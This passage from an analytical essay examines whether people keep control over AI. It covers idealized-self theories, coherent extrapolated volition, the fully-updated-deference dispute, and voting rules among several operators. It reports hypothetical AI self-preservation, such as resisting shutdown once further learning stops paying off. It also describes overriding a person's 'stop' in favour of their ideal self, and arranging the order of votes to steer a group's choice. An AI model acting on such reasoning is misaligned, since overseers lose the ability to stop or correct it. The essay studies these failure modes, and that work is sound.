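One response is to simulate many versions of the person, each developing along a different path, and let them vote and trade like a parliament. This deals with the conflicting voices and removes the need for amnesia, but somebody has to decide which versions to include. If most possible paths drive people mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament will be mad. It also doesn't clearly help with the last problem.

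Rosati's objections, as Norlin explains them, concern the link between the actual person and their idealized advisor. An advisor needs empathy to understand how it feels to hear your faults pointed out. But an actual person without empathy may not care what the empathetic advisor wants for them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like them to.

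Rosati also doubts that such an advisor is possible. We can compare two flavours of ice cream without becoming different people. But to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, an advisor would have to be so changeable that no settled character remained to prefer one life to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. Norlin adds that both objections concern full information, so they don't apply to the modest version.

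Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for AI in 2004. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and were more like the people we wish we were. A first AI would work this out and use it to set the goals of a far more powerful AI, acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Because it is a method for finding out what people value, not a definition of value, it could tolerate some errors that would refute a philosophical theory. But it would still have to deal with conflicting voices, and its errors could do great harm if nobody can reverse them.

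### When an ideal self overrules "stop"

An AI that follows a person's ideal self is a kind of preference-reader. Suppose the ideal self would agree with the actual person's instruction on 80 of 100 occasions. The outcome then matches the instruction 80% of the time, but setting the instruction to "stop", do(H = stop), doesn't change the outcome on any of the 100 occasions. The person may get what they would want on perfect reflection, but they have no control over the outcome.

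A defender can say that the instruction still matters as evidence of what the ideal self would want, but other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that the ideal self wants a project to continue, and knows that people's instructions match their ideal wishes nine times in ten. If the person says "stop", the odds in favour of continuing fall from 99:1 to 11:1. The AI is still 92% sure, so it continues.

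An AI that overrides a person's "stop" to follow their ideal self may do them good if its picture of that self is right. But if the picture is wrong, the person has lost the obvious way to correct it. Nobody can check the AI's claim about what the ideal self would say, because nobody can ask that self. Anyone running such an AI could therefore call any outcome the result of human control.

The ideal self might want the AI to follow the actual person's instructions, since many people would rather make their own mistakes. The AI would then stop when told to, but only as long as it believed that the ideal self permitted this. On Pettit's view of freedom, the person would still have control only by permission.

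A more promising answer lets the actual person decide how to use idealization. A committed environmentalist might, on reflection, become a marine biologist, a green investor or a saboteur, and some of these ideal selves would be horrified by the others. Full information doesn't single out one of them, but the person can choose which to take advice from and when to stop listening. The outcome then depends on the actual person's choices, and idealization improves the advice they get.

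### Deference that runs out

Some researchers hope that an AI will accept correction if it is uncertain what people want. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley has developed this idea through *assistance games*, a newer name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The worry, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the AI will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what they want.

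*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with the example of an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. That rules out the first theory, and if the AI guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want by themselves. By the AI's own standard, being switched off is better if their efforts are worth more than half of what it could achieve with perfect knowledge. With 1,000 equally likely theories left, the threshold would be a thousandth.

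However, the AI can do better than with either option by refusing to be switched off, finding out which theory is true, and then acting on it. Once it has learned everything it can from people's behaviour, it has nothing to gain by deferring to them. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while still uncertain.

That would be harmless if the AI always arrived at the truth. But suppose a design mistake gave it the goal of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It would take great care to get the colour right, and the outcome would still be terrible.

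Russell replied that the AI would go on deferring. If continuing to observe might do any harm, such as using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure people would allow it, so it would ask first. It would act without asking only if it was certain of their answer, and it could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Even if its final theory was slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than if they had acted alone.

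Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of its remaining theories. He believes that every learning rule anyone knows how to write would leave this average far from what people value. The article concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that nobody can correct.

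Russell's argument is mainly about whether people benefit. Their *control* can fade even if the AI learns their wants perfectly. Suppose an action is worth 1 to a person if they want it and −1 if they don't, and the AI believes with probability p that they want it. The person gives the right answer nine times in ten. The AI can expect

- p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it acts without asking
- 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1 if it asks and obeys

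Asking is better only while p is below 0.9. Above that, the AI's guess about what the person wants is more reliable than the person's answer, so the AI does better by ignoring the answer. An AI that defers in this way does so to collect information, and it defers only as long as people know something it doesn't. As it gets better at predicting what people want, their instructions have less effect on what it does.

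### Whose "stop"?

The discussion so far has involved only one person. The formula in *Stop button* compares a situation in which a human tries to stop the AI with one in which no human does. Taken literally, this would let the AI carry on only if nobody on Earth wanted it stopped. tailcalled considered that unrealistic and suggested counting a single person, or whoever is nearby, but did not know what the AI should do if nobody was nearby.

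Listing the people who count isn't enough, because somebody else may control what they want. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, hostile aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press the button. The AI presses it for them and gets a perfect score, and the aliens win. The problem of manipulation returns even though the right people are on the list, because the aliens gave them their wants.

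When people disagree only because some are mistaken, the best voting rule is easy to work out. Suppose five operators each judge correctly nine times in ten, independently of one another.

| Rule | Stops when it should | Stops when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one operator can stop the project | 99.999% | 41% |
| A majority is needed | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.001% |

The first rule may still be right for a dangerous project, because stopping needlessly usually does less harm than failing to stop.

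Voting is less satisfactory when people simply want different things. Under majority rule, if three of five operators always want to continue, the other two have no control, although the group has full control. Heitzig and Potham's formula can weigh one person's loss of power against another's gain, but it doesn't determine whose instruction an AI should follow when two people give opposite ones.

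Idealization would help if informed and thoughtful people agreed, but as Sobel argued against Smith, we have no guarantee that they would. Coherent extrapolated volition gives no guidance where wishes conflict. Carroll and colleagues considered a strict rule for one person whose preferences can change. An AI may act only if every self the person might become would like the result at least as much as the result of inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies this rule. If we required the same agreement from a large group, an AI could seldom act.

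A group may not even have a single preference to follow. Suppose three operators rank the options as follows:

- Ann prefers stopping, then pausing, then continuing.
- Ben prefers pausing, then continuing, then stopping.
- Cara prefers continuing, then stopping, then pausing.

Two of the three people prefer stopping to pausing, two prefer pausing to continuing, and two prefer continuing to stopping. Whatever the group does, a majority would prefer something else. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means that the result can depend on the order of the votes.

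| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | Stop | Stop or continue | Continue |
| Pause or continue | Pause | Pause or stop | Stop |
| Continue or stop | Continue | Continue or pause | Pause |

An AI that arranges the votes can therefore choose the result without changing what anyone wants, hiding any facts or disobeying any decision. The operators keep control as a group only if they set the voting procedure themselves, before the AI knows how they will vote.
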